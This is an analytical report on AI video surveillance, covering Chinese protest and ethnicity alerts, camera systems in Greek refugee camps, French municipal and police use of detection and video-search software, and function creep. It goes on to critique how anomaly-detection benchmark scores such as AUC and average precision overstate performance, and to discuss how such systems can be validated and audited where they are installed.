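IPVM, an American trade publication on video surveillance, found many of the Chinese examples by reading manufacturers' documents. In December 2022 it reported that Hikvision, a very large Chinese camera maker, offered police in China software that let them set up alarms for unlawful assemblies, processions and demonstrations, listed alongside gambling and fire hazards. The list also included religion and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, until IPVM contacted the company. In 2023 IPVM reported that Dahua, another large Chinese manufacturer, was marketing software that alerts police when somebody unfurls a banner.

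The banner alert is technically plausible, because a banner is a visible object. An alarm for unlawful assembly is less plausible, because whether a gathering is lawful depends on a permit, which doesn't appear on camera. The alarm may be a crowd detector with a political label, or just a category that an officer picks when filing an incident. The documents are good evidence of what the companies thought police would want, but they only weakly support conclusions about what the cameras could do.

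An ethnicity alert is an event rule triggered by the presence of someone from a particular ethnic group, whatever they are doing. In December 2020, IPVM and the Washington Post published an internal Huawei report on a 2018 test with Megvii, a face recognition company. The system could send the police an alarm when a camera identified a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority. Huawei replied that this was only a test and had not been used in the real world. Megvii said that it did not design its products to target ethnic groups.

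The best-known evidence of actual use is a New York Times investigation from April 2019. In one month, police in the city of Sanmenxia ran a system that checked 500,000 times whether people were Uyghurs. Procurement documents showed that nearly two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought similar technology since 2018. The 500,000 figure counts checks, not Uyghurs, and does not measure how often the system was right. Accuracy hardly matters to the people it sorted, because it singled them out for their ethnicity whether or not it classified them correctly.

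The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to measure whether such purchases have an effect. Their 2023 paper *AI-tocracy* combined records of local unrest in China with government contracts for face recognition. Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest, and unrest then became less likely. Because places that buy cameras may differ from others in many ways, the economists used the weather as a kind of natural experiment. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it did so less where the authorities had bought more face recognition. This is stronger evidence than marketing claims, but it concerns face recognition bought by whole localities and can't show whether an alert for gatherings or banners ever stopped a protest.

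### Refugee camps in Greece

Greece's Ministry of Migration and Asylum runs a system called Centaur in its camps for asylum seekers, which it introduced on the Aegean islands from 2021. Cameras and drones film the camps, and staff can watch the footage from a control room at the ministry in Athens. The ministry described the system as including algorithmic behaviour analysis and alarms for perimeter breaches. A companion system, Hyperion, controls entry and exit with cards and fingerprints.

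The ministry presented Centaur as protection for residents, staff and property. That aim has some basis, since fire destroyed the Moria camp on Lesbos in 2020. But asylum seekers cannot easily avoid the cameras by living elsewhere, as a metro passenger sometimes can by taking a bus. Anyone in the camp who objects must complain to the same ministry that handles asylum claims.

In early 2022 the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, two other organisations and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula, all from outside the camps, asked the Greek data protection authority to investigate. In April 2024 the authority fined the ministry €175,000 for not properly assessing the risks to people's data in time and not cooperating fully with the investigation. It gave the ministry three months to correct these failures.

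This is stronger evidence than the Chinese product lists because a regulator questioned the operator and reached a decision. However, it concerns how the ministry introduced the system. The regulator did not test the behaviour analysis, so its decision does not establish what the software flagged or what happened to the people concerned.

### French cities outside the trial

Several French cities used similar software before the 2023 law, or on terms that the law did not cover. Technopolice, a campaign by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, has collected documents on them since 2019. Its dossier, *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), reproduces lists of events from a contract in Vannes and a specification in Marseille. The campaigners describe software that can look for people lying on the ground, people standing still, graffiti writers, fights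 and gatherings. They wrote the dossier to persuade parliament to reject the law, so its conclusions are partisan, but contracts and specifications are reasonable evidence of what cities ordered.

*Reims*, a StreetPress investigation that a user reposted on the Technopolice forum, reports that the city's municipal police began a one-year experiment in 2021 with Savari, a product of the defence and technology company Thales. The police used it to spot gatherings and intrusions automatically and to identify weapons and vehicles. Nobody told the residents or the opposition councillors. This secrecy did harm even if Savari never made a mistake, because people cannot challenge a system they don't know about.

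In 2021, La Quadrature du Net challenged the analysis software used by Moirans, a small town near Grenoble. The administrative court in Grenoble ruled its use illegal in January 2025. La Quadrature du Net's *Activity Report 2025* (2026) notes that many other French municipalities use the same software.

#### Toulouse

In October 2026, Jusquiame revealed that the municipal police in Toulouse had tested software from Orasio, a French start-up. The trial ran from 22 March, apparently in 2025, to 1 February 2026. Jusquiame says the software detects, classifies and follows people or vehicles. These are general abilities that could be used to search for a lost child or to monitor a picket line.

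Jusquiame calls the legal position unclear, while La Quadrature du Net considers such software illegal. Orasio's co-founder, Florian Fournier, gave the assurance on the television channel BFM Business in May 2025 about finding a wanted person live. He was speaking of a future change in the law, so his remark is not evidence that Toulouse searched for faces.

Toulouse had 710 cameras and 43 video operators. If all 43 were on duty at once, each would have 16 or 17 cameras, compared with 1,400 for an SNCF operator on the same assumption. Real shifts are smaller, but the usual argument that nobody could watch so many screens is still weaker in Toulouse. The argument may soon become stronger there, because the city eventually wants a camera in every street. McCulloch (2026) reports in *Toulouse to boost number of security cameras in city* that it will install 152 more in 2027 for €2.7 million,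 bringing the total to 925.

### Searching the protests of October 2026

On 17 and 18 October 2026, looting broke out in France alongside a protest movement that school students had started and cost-of-living campaigners had joined. The prime minister announced a "massive" law enforcement operation (Euronews, *France launches 'massive' law enforcement operation, PM says*, 2026). Investigators had thousands of hours of video from street cameras, social media and a website where the public could send in recordings.

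They searched it with Citadel, Orasio's product. Bernard (2026) explains in *La police utilise Citadel, une IA surpuissante, pour traquer les pilleurs* that an investigator types a description and Citadel returns the matching parts of the videos. Fournier's example was a person with a black balaclava, a green Adidas backpack and white Nike shoes. After investigators find such a person in one video, Citadel can look for them in all the others. It can also detect abnormal situations, so the same product can be used to detect anomalies and to search for a particular person.

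Fournier says that Citadel does not use face recognition, but Off Investigation's *Orasio veut vendre sa reconnaissance faciale aux pouvoirs publics* (2026) describes his company as trying to sell face recognition to public authorities. Both can be true if the company has the technology but leaves it out of Citadel.

The police can still identify faces with another tool. The justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, said they would compare the videos with the TAJ, a national police file of past cases. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) points out that the file can include people who were never prosecuted, and cites a report by the news site Disclose that police ran face searches on it up to a million times in 2024. An investigator could find the clearest picture of somebody with a clothing search, then identify them with a face search. A promise about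 only one of these tools therefore gives limited protection.

A description of clothes also fits people who did nothing wrong. Bernard notes that most of the looters wore black from head to toe and most had covered their faces. Suppose the footage shows 1,000 people in black hoods, 100 of whom looted a shop. A search for black hoods that makes no mistakes will return nine other people for every looter. Many of these other people may have been demonstrating peacefully, and they now appear in a criminal investigation. A query that includes a green backpack is much narrower, so the harm depends heavily on what the investigator types.

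#### From looting to gatherings

A second product came closer to monitoring protest itself. UZA (2026), Uzbekistan's national news agency, reports that the company Senai analysed 4,302 videos of violence and more than 210 live streams from Paris on 17 October. Its platform picked out upcoming gatherings, possible targets for looters and messages about what the police were doing. UZA was summarising another outlet, and it names neither that outlet nor Senai's customer. The figures show how much material Senai processed but not how accurately.

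If the report is accurate, Senai's platform resembles the Chinese alert for assemblies in that it flags something that is not an offence, in this case a gathering that has not started yet. But Senai's material came partly from videos that people had posted themselves, whereas Hikvision's list was for police surveillance software. UZA also reports that police in France, Italy and Spain increasingly use such tools during unrest, and that the suppliers sometimes work through other contractors, which makes it harder for the public to find out who uses which tools.

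### Forecasting riots

A few days after the looting, *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, 2026) reported that the French police were trying out AI to predict crowd movements and prevent riots, as several other countries have done. The official trial around the Olympics also covered crowd movement, but its software raised an alert when people in view were already moving, whereas a forecast sends the police to people who have not done anything.

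Riots are rare, so low precision is a problem for forecasts too. Suppose 5 of 1,000 gatherings would turn into riots. A model predicts 4 of those 5 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The police would receive about 54 warnings, about 50 of them for gatherings that would have stayed peaceful. People at those gatherings might face more officers, searches or a ban.

It is also hard to find out how often the model was wrong. If the police send many officers in response to a warning and no riot follows, the warning may have been false or the response may have worked, and the police could count the quiet evening as a success either way. A force could tell these apart by recording forecasts for some months without showing them to commanders, then checking what happened. But it would be ignoring warnings that might be right, and few police chiefs would want to defend that after a riot.

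### How the purpose changes without a new camera

Function creep is the spread of a system beyond its approved purpose. With older equipment, a new purpose often required a new device, and buying one left invoices and a budget line and sometimes led to a council debate. Toulouse's 152 extra cameras, for example, cost €2.7 million and made the news. Detection software can apply any number of rules to the same video, so a new purpose no longer requires a new camera.

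The change can be very small. In the French trial, operators often set the limit for crowd alerts at five people per square metre, which is 300 people in a zone of 60 square metres. If somebody changes the limit to 0.2, the alert goes off at 12 people, so a small picket could trigger it. The table gives more invented examples.

| What the operator edits | Approved purpose | Purpose after the edit |
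|---|---|---|
| Density limit | Prevent a crush (5 people per square metre) | Spot a small gathering (0.2 per square metre) |
| Zone on the picture | Keep people off a railway track | Report anyone on the town hall steps |
| Waiting time | Find a suitcase left for an hour | Move on people who sit in the station for an hour |
| Text prompt | "An unattended suitcase" | "A person holding a banner" |

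The third change needs a product that can apply a waiting time to people as well as objects, which most trackers can do. The fourth is the easiest because the operator only has to type a few words. An outsider looking at the cameras will notice none of the four changes. They can be discovered only from a record of settings and queries, if the software keeps one and somebody reads it.

A supplier can also widen a system's purpose for all its customers at once. Flock, the American company with the network of plate-reading cameras, has insisted for years that its cameras cannot recognise, identify or follow individuals. An article on Developpez.com, *Bien qu'il affirme le contraire depuis des années, Flock développe un système*, summarises an investigation which found that the company has developed a tool to search for people and vehicles by their patterns of movement alone. The police would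 not need a number plate, a name or an offence to start a search. A town that agreed to plate readers to find stolen cars could end up with a system that also searches for people.

Cannes took a third route by adding a second product, Citadel, which it began testing on 23 January 2025 while still taking part in the official trial. Kassis, in *Cannes Expands AI Integration Across Municipal Services*, describes the aim as faster review of recorded video for judicial purposes. The two projects had separate stated purposes, but together they allowed software to analyse video of people both live and afterwards. Citadel reached the Interior Ministry in June 2026, and four months later investigators were using it on footage from protests.

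### The security case

The people who use these systems are responding to real crimes. Looters can sell or hide stolen goods within days, and officers cannot watch thousands of hours of video in that time. A search that starts from a robbed shop is narrower than permanent surveillance, because investigators already know a crime took place. If the software skips the hours when nothing relevant happens, officers may look at fewer uninvolved people than if they watched everything.

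For live alerts, the Paris police make a similar argument about scale. *Les 30 000 caméras de la préfecture de police*, a report from the photo agency Hans Lucas, puts the number of cameras in their area at more than 30,000, far too many for people to watch. The police chief presents the software as a decision aid and says an officer always examines each alert. This is a sensible safeguard against errors, such as mistaking a bucket for a suitcase, but it doesn't protect people from being targeted deliberately. If the software is set to flag banners, the officer will see a banner and confirm that the alert is correct.

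Jusquiame doubts that the cameras do much for security and links to a 2019 review of 40 years of research by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues. The review is less negative than the article. It found that crime fell by about 13% where there were cameras, most clearly in car parks, but that there was no significant effect on violent crime or disorder. This supports Jusquiame on riots but not on theft from cars. The review also measured prevention, while the case for Citadel rests on catching people afterwards, which needs its own evidence. It would help a lot to know how many suspects investigators found only through the software and how many people they wrongly stopped.

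### Do purpose limits answer the objection?

One response is to permit the software for a few named purposes and forbid the rest. A 2023 report from the Assemblée nationale supported this approach. It described AI cameras as having real potential, called the lack of law on them regrettable and argued that users must define the uses in advance. Technopolice considers legalising one use at a time a dead end and wants a ban.

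The limits in the French trial restrained its operators. SNCF and RATP, for example, gave up searching by clothing. Such limits are harder to enforce because some detectors largely ignore the definition a user types, but nothing in the trial suggests that the operators secretly changed their purpose.

The limits had much less effect outside the trial. Toulouse tested its software without being one of the four operators, and Citadel works on recordings, whereas the trial concerned live video. Technopolice argued in 2023 that the distinction between live and recorded video makes no technical sense because the same algorithms analyze both, and it is right about the software. The distinction still matters to the people on camera, since a search after a robbery responds to a known crime, while a live alert may be raised when there has been none. But a law that covers only live alerts does not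 prevent the same analysis of the recording a few minutes later.

The limits also changed. Technopolice predicted in January 2023 that the state would not give up the technology when the trial ended in 2025. The government then tried to extend the trial to 2027 through a transport law, despite an evaluation that La Quadrature du Net (2026) calls rather negative. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it did not belong in a transport law. In May 2026 the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), known as the RIPOST bill, again contained an article to prolong and widen the trial. According to Hans Lucas, the new law extends it to buildings and other places open to the public that face a threat of terrorism or serious harm to people.

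Supporters can fairly reply that parliament debated these steps in public, unlike the experiment in Reims, and that a democracy may change its laws. But people who accepted the cameras in 2023 because they were for the Olympics did not get what was promised. A majority can remove a limit on what the cameras are used for, and looting can change what a majority wants within a weekend.

Limiting the software to certain purposes would not prevent all harm, even if everyone always obeyed the limit, because a permitted purpose can itself be harmful. A Chinese police force that sets an alarm for demonstrations is using the product as intended. The Greek ministry also used its system as intended, to watch the camps. Such cases call for a rule that protects certain people and activities from being targeted, whatever the stated purpose. Some French deputies proposed such a rule in the Assemblée nationale,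 as an amendment to the RIPOST bill. It would have banned use of the software at demonstrations and at political, trade union and other campaigning gatherings.

That rule would have been difficult to apply on 17 October 2026, when there were both demonstrations and looting. The police would have had to switch detection off near the demonstrations when they most wanted it, which would have reduced security, or decide for themselves where the protest ended and the riot began, even though the rule is supposed to restrain them.

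## What do benchmark scores say about performance in use?

A detector can score above 90% on a standard benchmark and still raise hundreds of false alarms for every real event. Benchmarks measure how well a model ranks video frames from harmless to abnormal. In a control room, the usefulness of its alarms also depends on the threshold, on how the software groups frames into incidents and, above all, on how rare the event is. Two audits from 2026 found that the usual benchmark score depends very little on whether a model can find the moment when something happens.

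### Four benchmarks and their top scores

Researchers run a detector on public test videos in which people have marked the abnormal frames. The detector gives each frame an anomaly score, and a program compares the scores with the marks, so no operator takes part in the test.

| Benchmark | Test videos | Videos with an anomaly | Test frames | Scenes | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 199 | 44 | 143,000 | 13 scenes on a campus | 98.0% AUC |
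| UCF-Crime | 290 | 140 | 1.11 million | Hundreds of cameras | 91.6% AUC |
| XD-Violence | 800 | 500 | 2.33 million | Many, including film scenes | 87.7% average precision |
| MSAD | 240 | 120 | 146,000 | 14 kinds of place | 94.2% AUC |

The video and frame counts come from *Look Inside Each Video* (Song and Lee, 2026). With training videos included, UCF-Crime has 1,900 videos and XD-Violence has 4,754, according to *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026).

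The scores are the highest in several comparison tables from 2026, though some of the detectors are older. Song and Lee got 98.0% on ShanghaiTech by retraining S3R, a detector from 2022. Abdulaziz and Bondarev list 91.6% for GS-MoE on UCF-Crime, and Wang and colleagues list 87.7% for Holmes-VAU on XD-Violence. The MSAD figure is for SST-WSVADL and comes from a table in D'Amicantonio's *Region-VAD* (2026). Methods that need no training on anomaly videos score nearly as high on XD-Violence, where *VIDE* (2026) reaches an average precision of 86.5%.

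Scores reported on the same benchmark can come from different test videos. Researchers who train on normal footage alone test on a different set of 107 ShanghaiTech videos, all of which contain an anomaly. The best score that Song and Lee list for this set is 89.3%. Because the test sets differ, the 98% and 89% scores do not show which detector is better.

### AUC and average precision on six frames

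Suppose a test set has only six frames. Video A shows a fight that begins after the first frame, and nothing happens in video B. The scores are invented.

| Frame | Video | What it shows | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Normal | 0.65 |
| 2 | A | Fight | 0.70 |
| 3 | A | Fight | 0.60 |
| 4 | B | Normal | 0.30 |
| 5 | B | Normal | 0.20 |
| 6 | B | Normal | 0.10 |

The frame-level AUC is how often an abnormal frame scores higher than a normal one, across all such pairs, with ties counting as half. Two abnormal and four normal frames make eight pairs. Frame 2 scores higher than all four normal frames, and frame 3 scores higher than frames 4, 5 and 6 but lower than frame 1, so the AUC is 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5%. Random scores would give about 50%.

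Average precision is calculated from a list of frames ranked from highest score to lowest. For each abnormal frame, precision is the share of frames from the top of the list through that frame that are abnormal. Average precision is the mean of these shares. Frame 2 ranks first, so its share is 1 out of 1. Frame 3 ranks third, after one normal frame, so its share is 2 out of 3. The average precision is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 83%.

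A detector that scores frames at random gets an average precision roughly equal to the share of abnormal frames in the test set, so a high value is harder to reach when anomalies are rare. AUC doesn't change with rarity as long as the distribution of scores within each group, abnormal and normal, stays the same. On UCF-Crime, where about 8% of the test frames are abnormal, VadCLIP has an AUC of 88% but an average precision of 34%.

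### Does the score test whether a model finds the event?

In the six-frame example, the model's scores do not show when the fight starts. Within video A, one fight frame scores above the normal frame and the other scores below it, which is no better than chance. The AUC is still high because video A as a whole scores higher than video B.

In *Look Inside Each Video*, Song and Lee examined whether the same thing happens on real benchmarks. They split the pairs of frames into those from the same video and those from different videos. The AUC is then exactly

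AUC = w × (AUC within videos) + (1 − w) × (AUC across videos)

where w is the share of pairs from the same video. In the example, two of the eight pairs come from video A, so the AUC is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 100% = 87.5%.

The share w shrinks as a test set grows. If the test set contained ten copies of video B, 61 of 62 pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would rise to 98.4%, but the model would be just as bad at finding the start of the fight. Song and Lee call this effect "temporal dilution".

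On the four benchmarks in the table below, w is less than 0.5%. If a detector on UCF-Crime went from random to perfect ranking within every video, and nothing else changed, its AUC would rise by only 0.19 percentage points.

#### One score for a whole video

Song and Lee then trained simple classifiers that give each video a single score, and copied that score to every frame. Such a classifier cannot find an event within a video. They also calculated the highest AUC possible with one score per video, using the correct answers to put the videos in the ideal order.

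| Benchmark | Pairs from the same video | Best trained classifier, one score per video | Best possible, one score per video | Highest AUC of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 0.14% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| UCF-Crime | 0.39% | 81.4% | 93.0% | 91.6% |
| XD-Violence | 0.07% | 90.8% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| MSAD | 0.21% | 89.8% | 96.9% | 94.2% |

The last column comes from the same comparison tables as before. On three of the four benchmarks, even the best detector scores lower than one could by assigning each video a single well-chosen score for all its frames. A detector can therefore have a high AUC without being able to locate events in time.

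#### Removing the timing from real detectors

To test whether real detectors get high scores without locating events, Song and Lee trained five weakly supervised detectors on each of the four benchmarks with two kinds of ready-made video features. They repeated each combination three times, for 120 runs in total. They then replaced every frame's score with the average for its video and recalculated the AUC. In the six-frame example, frames 1 to 3 would all get 0.65, and the AUC would still be 87.5%.

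The median run kept 98.8% of its margin above chance, and 116 of the 120 runs kept at least 90%. Runs lost the most margin on UCF-Crime, where the median run kept 92.6% and the lowest kept 78.1%. Song and Lee also checked 13 results from models or scores that other researchers had released, and the median result kept 91.4%. VadCLIP, for example, fell only from 88.0% to 84.4% on UCF-Crime.

Some detectors do locate events well. TrajVAD-P, which learns how people normally move, has an AUC of 91.6% within the ShanghaiTech videos and 88.6% overall. When Song and Lee averaged its scores, the overall figure dropped to 61.9%, partly because knowing which videos are suspicious helps less when all 107 test videos contain an anomaly. The overall AUC before averaging does not show this difference between detectors.

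#### The wrong winner

The problem also affects which detector looks best. Song and Lee compared 180 pairs of detector set-ups, and in 78 of them the one with the higher overall AUC was worse within videos. On ShanghaiTech, the detector CLIP-TSA beat RTFM by only 1.7 points overall but by 37.6 points within videos. RTFM's overall AUC was 96.1%, although its ranking within videos was slightly worse than chance.

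Abdulaziz and Bondarev reached a similar conclusion on UCF-Crime with mostly different detectors. GS-MoE and VadCLIP are four points apart on the usual AUC but 19 points apart on the average of each video's AUC (86.8% and 67.6%).

They also tested whether the benchmark is large enough to rank detectors. They drew 290 videos at random from the test set 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated every AUC each time. If the higher-scoring detector in a pair often changed between draws, they treated the comparison as unsettled. With the usual AUC, 34 of 120 comparisons were settled, 25 of them between detectors with different backbones. No comparison between detectors on the same backbone was settled when the margin was 0.4 to 0.5 points, although recent papers claim progress from margins that small.

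#### What the usual AUC is still good for

Comparisons between videos matter when a city uses one threshold for all its cameras. If it has 300 cameras, a fight on one has to score higher than ordinary activity on the other 299. But benchmark videos also differ in ways unrelated to crime, such as resolution, and those differences affect models' scores. An operator who sets a separate threshold for each camera mainly needs a model that ranks events well within that camera's footage.

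An AUC computed within videos also has weaknesses. It leaves out videos in which nothing happens, where most false alarms would occur in practice. It also depends on when annotators think an event begins, which they often disagree about. If videos are weighted by their number of pairs, a few long ones dominate the result. Song and Lee calculate that the result on MSAD is as concentrated as if it came from about eight equally weighted videos. They recommend reporting the within-video AUC as a supplement to the usual AUC.

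### From a score to an alarm

AUC combines the results for every threshold, but a control room has to choose one. Its staff need to know how many events they will catch and how many false alarms they will get at that threshold. Research papers rarely report these figures. Of the 113 papers published between 2018 and 2026 that Song and Lee surveyed, all but one reported a frame-level AUC or average precision, but only eight reported a false-alarm rate.

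#### An answer is not a score

Vision-language models add a difficulty because many systems use the model's written answer as the anomaly score. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, measured how much information is lost this way. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 56% for one clip and 94% for another, it answers "yes" both times and the clips get the same score. Song and Lee call this loss "rank compression".

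Their alternative uses the probabilities of all the permitted answers:

score = sum of (value of each answer × its probability)

With "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, the two clips would score 0.56 and 0.94. Song and Lee compared the two methods on four openly available models with about 8 billion parameters each, using the same outputs for both methods. They also varied the answers the model could choose from.

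| Permitted answers | UCF-Crime AUC, answer only | UCF-Crime AUC, probabilities | XD-Violence average precision, answer only | XD-Violence average precision, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 72.2% | 85.3% | 49.4% | 69.0% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 78.7% | 84.4% | 58.7% | 66.9% |
| 0.0 to 9.0 in steps of 0.1 | 79.7% | 84.2% | 60.2% | 66.9% |
| Average of all seven scales tested | 77.0% | 84.6% | 56.2% | 67.2% |

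The probabilities gave better results in all 112 comparisons, including those on two benchmarks of photographs of objects with defects. Nearly all the gain came from separating clips that had received the same answer. The models used only about 13 of the 91 possible answers on the finest scale, which limits how much a finer scale helps.

This result means that developers can improve a detector without retraining it, and that a poor score from a model's written answers is weak evidence that the model cannot recognise anomalies. Song and Lee did not test commercial models, some of which may not give users the probabilities.

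The results are worse at a fixed threshold. When Song and Lee allowed false alarms on at most 1% of the normal frames in UCF-Crime, average recall was 1% with answers and 16% with probabilities. A model with an AUC of about 85% can therefore miss five out of six abnormal frames at that setting. It may miss a smaller share of events, since one flagged frame may be enough to alert somebody. But even flagging 1% of normal frames produces more than 14 minutes of false alarms per camera per day.

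#### Scores that depend on the calculation

Tied scores can also distort published results. The evaluation program for UCF-Crime processes tied frames one after another, as if the model had ranked them. The order in which the frames are stored could move the AUC by up to 31 points on average for scores based on answers, compared with a range of 0.2 points for scores based on probabilities.

Average precision has a similar problem, because some programs calculate it by drawing straight lines between the measured points of precision and recall and taking the area underneath. For one model's yes-or-no answers on XD-Violence, this method gave 74%, while the calculation used in the six-frame example gave 51%. No threshold that flagged anything had a precision above 52%, so the higher figure depends on combinations of precision and recall that the model could not achieve.

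### From frames to incidents

An operator responds to a ten-second fight as one event, though it spans 250 frames of video. If the detector's score moves above and below the threshold on alternate frames, the software could send 125 separate alarms. Joining them into one would not change the AUC.

Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Frames to Events*, turned the frame scores of existing detectors into incidents. They smoothed the scores, applied a threshold, took a majority vote in each short stretch of video and deleted detections that were too brief to be real. They then compared the start and end of each detected incident with those of the real one:

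overlap = time covered by both ÷ time covered by either

On NWPU Campus, a dataset with 137 abnormal events, three detectors based on body movements had frame-level AUCs of 62% to 64%. Fewer than 10% of the incidents they reported overlapped a real one by at least 20%.

This shows how poor the alarms can be when frame scores are mediocre, but the overlap rule is stricter than an operator would be. The average event in that dataset lasts 476 frames. An alarm covering only the first 90 frames of such an event has an overlap of 19% and counts as wrong, though it would have reached the control room while the event was still going on.

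Scoring by incident can also reward a detector that does not locate anything. In *Look Inside Each Video*, Song and Lee tried reporting each whole video as one incident. On MSAD, this scored higher than the incidents extracted from the detectors' own frame scores in 29 of 30 training runs, probably because the clips average only about 600 frames, so an event can fill much of one. On ShanghaiTech, reporting the whole video scored higher in only 7 of 30 runs.

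### Where in the picture?

A frame-level score also ignores where in the picture the software detected the anomaly. In *Street Scene*, Ramachandra and Jones (2019) give an example in which someone opens a car boot in the top left of the picture. Their software flagged a different part of the scene, but the frame still counted as a correct detection. An older alternative required the software to flag at least 40% of the abnormal pixels, but they point out that a developer could meet it by marking the whole picture whenever the software flagged anything.

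Two proposed criteria are stricter and compare the area the software flags with a box that a person has drawn around the event. Both accept a match if the shared area is at least 10% of the combined area.

- **The region-based criterion** counts the share of all abnormal boxes, over all frames, that the software matches.
- **The track-based criterion** follows each event through the video. An event counts as detected if the software matches at least 10% of its boxes.

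Both also count every false region, so three false detections in one frame count as three. The limits are low because boxes are imprecise and an operator doesn't need the software to flag an event in every frame.

Ramachandra and Jones tested the new criteria on their own dataset, which shows a two-lane street and contains 205 abnormal events of 17 kinds, such as jaywalking and cycling outside the bike lane. An autoencoder did about as well as one of their own methods on the frame-level measure, but much worse on those criteria, because it often flagged the wrong part of the picture.

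The criteria do not fully solve the problem, because the recommended summary figure averages the detection rate over settings that produce between zero and one false region per frame. At the dataset's 15 frames per second, one per frame is 54,000 false regions an hour, far more than any control room would accept.

#### Did other researchers adopt them?

Some studies have adopted these criteria, but the criteria have not replaced frame-level AUC. *ComplexVAD* (2025) uses them as its main measures, and *Learning Where and When* (2026) applies them to weakly supervised detectors. *Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions* (2025) reports them alongside AUC and notes that most studies using them keep the original 10% limits. *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), however, describes them as rarely used and recommends frame-level AUC, which it considers more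 robust. Frame-level AUC may suit comparisons of when detectors react, but it doesn't measure whether they react to the right thing.

The work of drawing a box around every event in every frame may have slowed adoption. UCF-Crime originally had only start and end times. Other researchers have since added boxes, and D'Amicantonio used them to check where in the frame several detectors locate events. The figures show the average overlap on UCF-Crime between the predicted box and the hand-drawn one.

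| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| VadCLIP | 22% |
| STPrompt | 24% |
| Box in the middle of the picture, same size as Region-VAD's | 34% |
| Region-VAD, D'Amicantonio's method | 45.7% |
| Box around the area where the pixels change most | 46.0% |

VadCLIP and STPrompt both have an AUC of 88% on UCF-Crime, but the boxes they draw to locate events are less accurate than a box fixed at the center of the frame. Region-VAD locates events much better, but a simple comparison of pixels between frames does so equally well. High overlap does not always show that a method can locate events. On XD-Violence, a box around the entire frame scores 69% because events fill that much of the frame on average.

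### Five events in 2.6 million windows

Even when a detector locates events perfectly, most of its alarms can be false because real events are so rare. Suppose a railway watches 300 cameras all day and divides the video into ten-second windows. Each camera produces 8,640 windows a day, for a total of 2,592,000, and five of them contain a real event. Software with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag four or five windows a day and raise about 2,600 false alarms.

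The detector will catch an average of 4.5 events a day and raise about 2,592 false alarms, or one every 33 seconds. About 0.17% of its alarms will be correct (precision = 4.5 ÷ 2,596.5). For half of the alarms to be correct, the railway would need a false-positive rate of about one in 576,000 windows.

Benchmark scores don't reflect this because anomalies are far more common in the test videos. Abnormal frames make up about 8% of the UCF-Crime test set and 23% of XD-Violence. In the railway example, about 0.0002% of windows are abnormal, a share roughly 40,000 times smaller than in UCF-Crime. If the vision-language models that Song and Lee tested had the same 16% recall and 1% false-positive rate on these windows, they would raise about 26,000 false alarms a day and catch, on average, fewer than one of the five events.

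#### Small zones and merged alarms

The railway can greatly improve precision without a better model. Suppose all five events are people on the tracks, which only 60 of the cameras can see. Each row of this invented example adds one change to the row above.

| Change | False alarms per day | Correct alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 cameras | 2,592 | 4.5 | 0.17% |
| Watch only the 60 track cameras | 518 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
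| Limit the rule to a zone on the tracks, with a false-positive rate of 0.01% | 52 | 4.5 | 8% |
| Merge repeated alarms, five windows to an alarm | 10 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Count 100 daily entries by railway staff as real events | 10 | 94.5 | 90% |

Choosing the cameras removes footage in which the event cannot occur. Drawing a small zone helps because most passengers, bags and reflections are outside it. Merging alarms helps because false ones tend to come in runs. A shadow that lies across the track for 50 seconds fills five windows, but an operator needs to see it only once.

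With these changes, the system no longer flags anything outside the zone, including fights on the platform. If it merges alarms for too long, a second person who follows the first onto the tracks may not set off a new one.

The last row differs only in counting alarms for staff as successes, since they are correct, although they are useless. With 105 events a day instead of five, precision rises from 30% to 90%, but the software still catches 4.5 trespassers and raises 10 false alarms.

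#### Why precision in the field can be far higher

This is how RATP's closed-zone alerts could reach 79% precision in the French trial, where many of the correct alerts flagged its own employees. RATP's settings also produced few alerts, about one per feed every three days across all event types. Of these 2,085 alerts, 516 were false. If the feeds ran around the clock, roughly one in 100,000 ten-second windows produced a false alert, about a hundredth of the 0.1% rate in the railway example.

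Other settings can produce far more alarms than the example. In Cannes, 170 per camera per day meant about one in every 51 windows.

A strict rule can therefore have high precision in use even if the detector it relies on would score poorly on a benchmark of crimes. A detector with a top benchmark score can also send a control room more alerts than its operators can handle.

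## How can a system be validated and audited where it is installed?

An operator can find out within days how often a detector raises false alerts at its own site, because staff only have to check the alerts and count the people who pass. Measuring what it misses is harder and usually requires staging the event. Comparing error rates between groups of people can take thousands of passes. The official test schemes can't replace this work, because they either test a product on footage from elsewhere or don't test it at any site.

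### What the French trial left unmeasured

The French trial produced almost no figures on missed events. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for operators to check the software against human observers, at least on a sample, but only some did, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to leave a bag unattended, walk into a closed zone or simulate the start of a fire to see whether an alert followed, but the operators did not run these tests.

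SNCF searched its command post's incident reports for events that the software should have caught. It found none for the cameras and periods in the trial, but this is weak evidence about recall. When SNCF looked into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, it found that none of the cameras set to measure crowd density could have shown it, so the crowding did not count as a miss. A site test should therefore count events in the whole area that the system is meant to protect.

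At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols in the closed area during a committee visit. Nobody had checked whether it had missed other patrols until the committee asked the police, who confirmed that those two were the only ones that day. Recall was therefore 100%, but a detector that catches only 22% of intruders would also catch both patrols about once in 20 tries.

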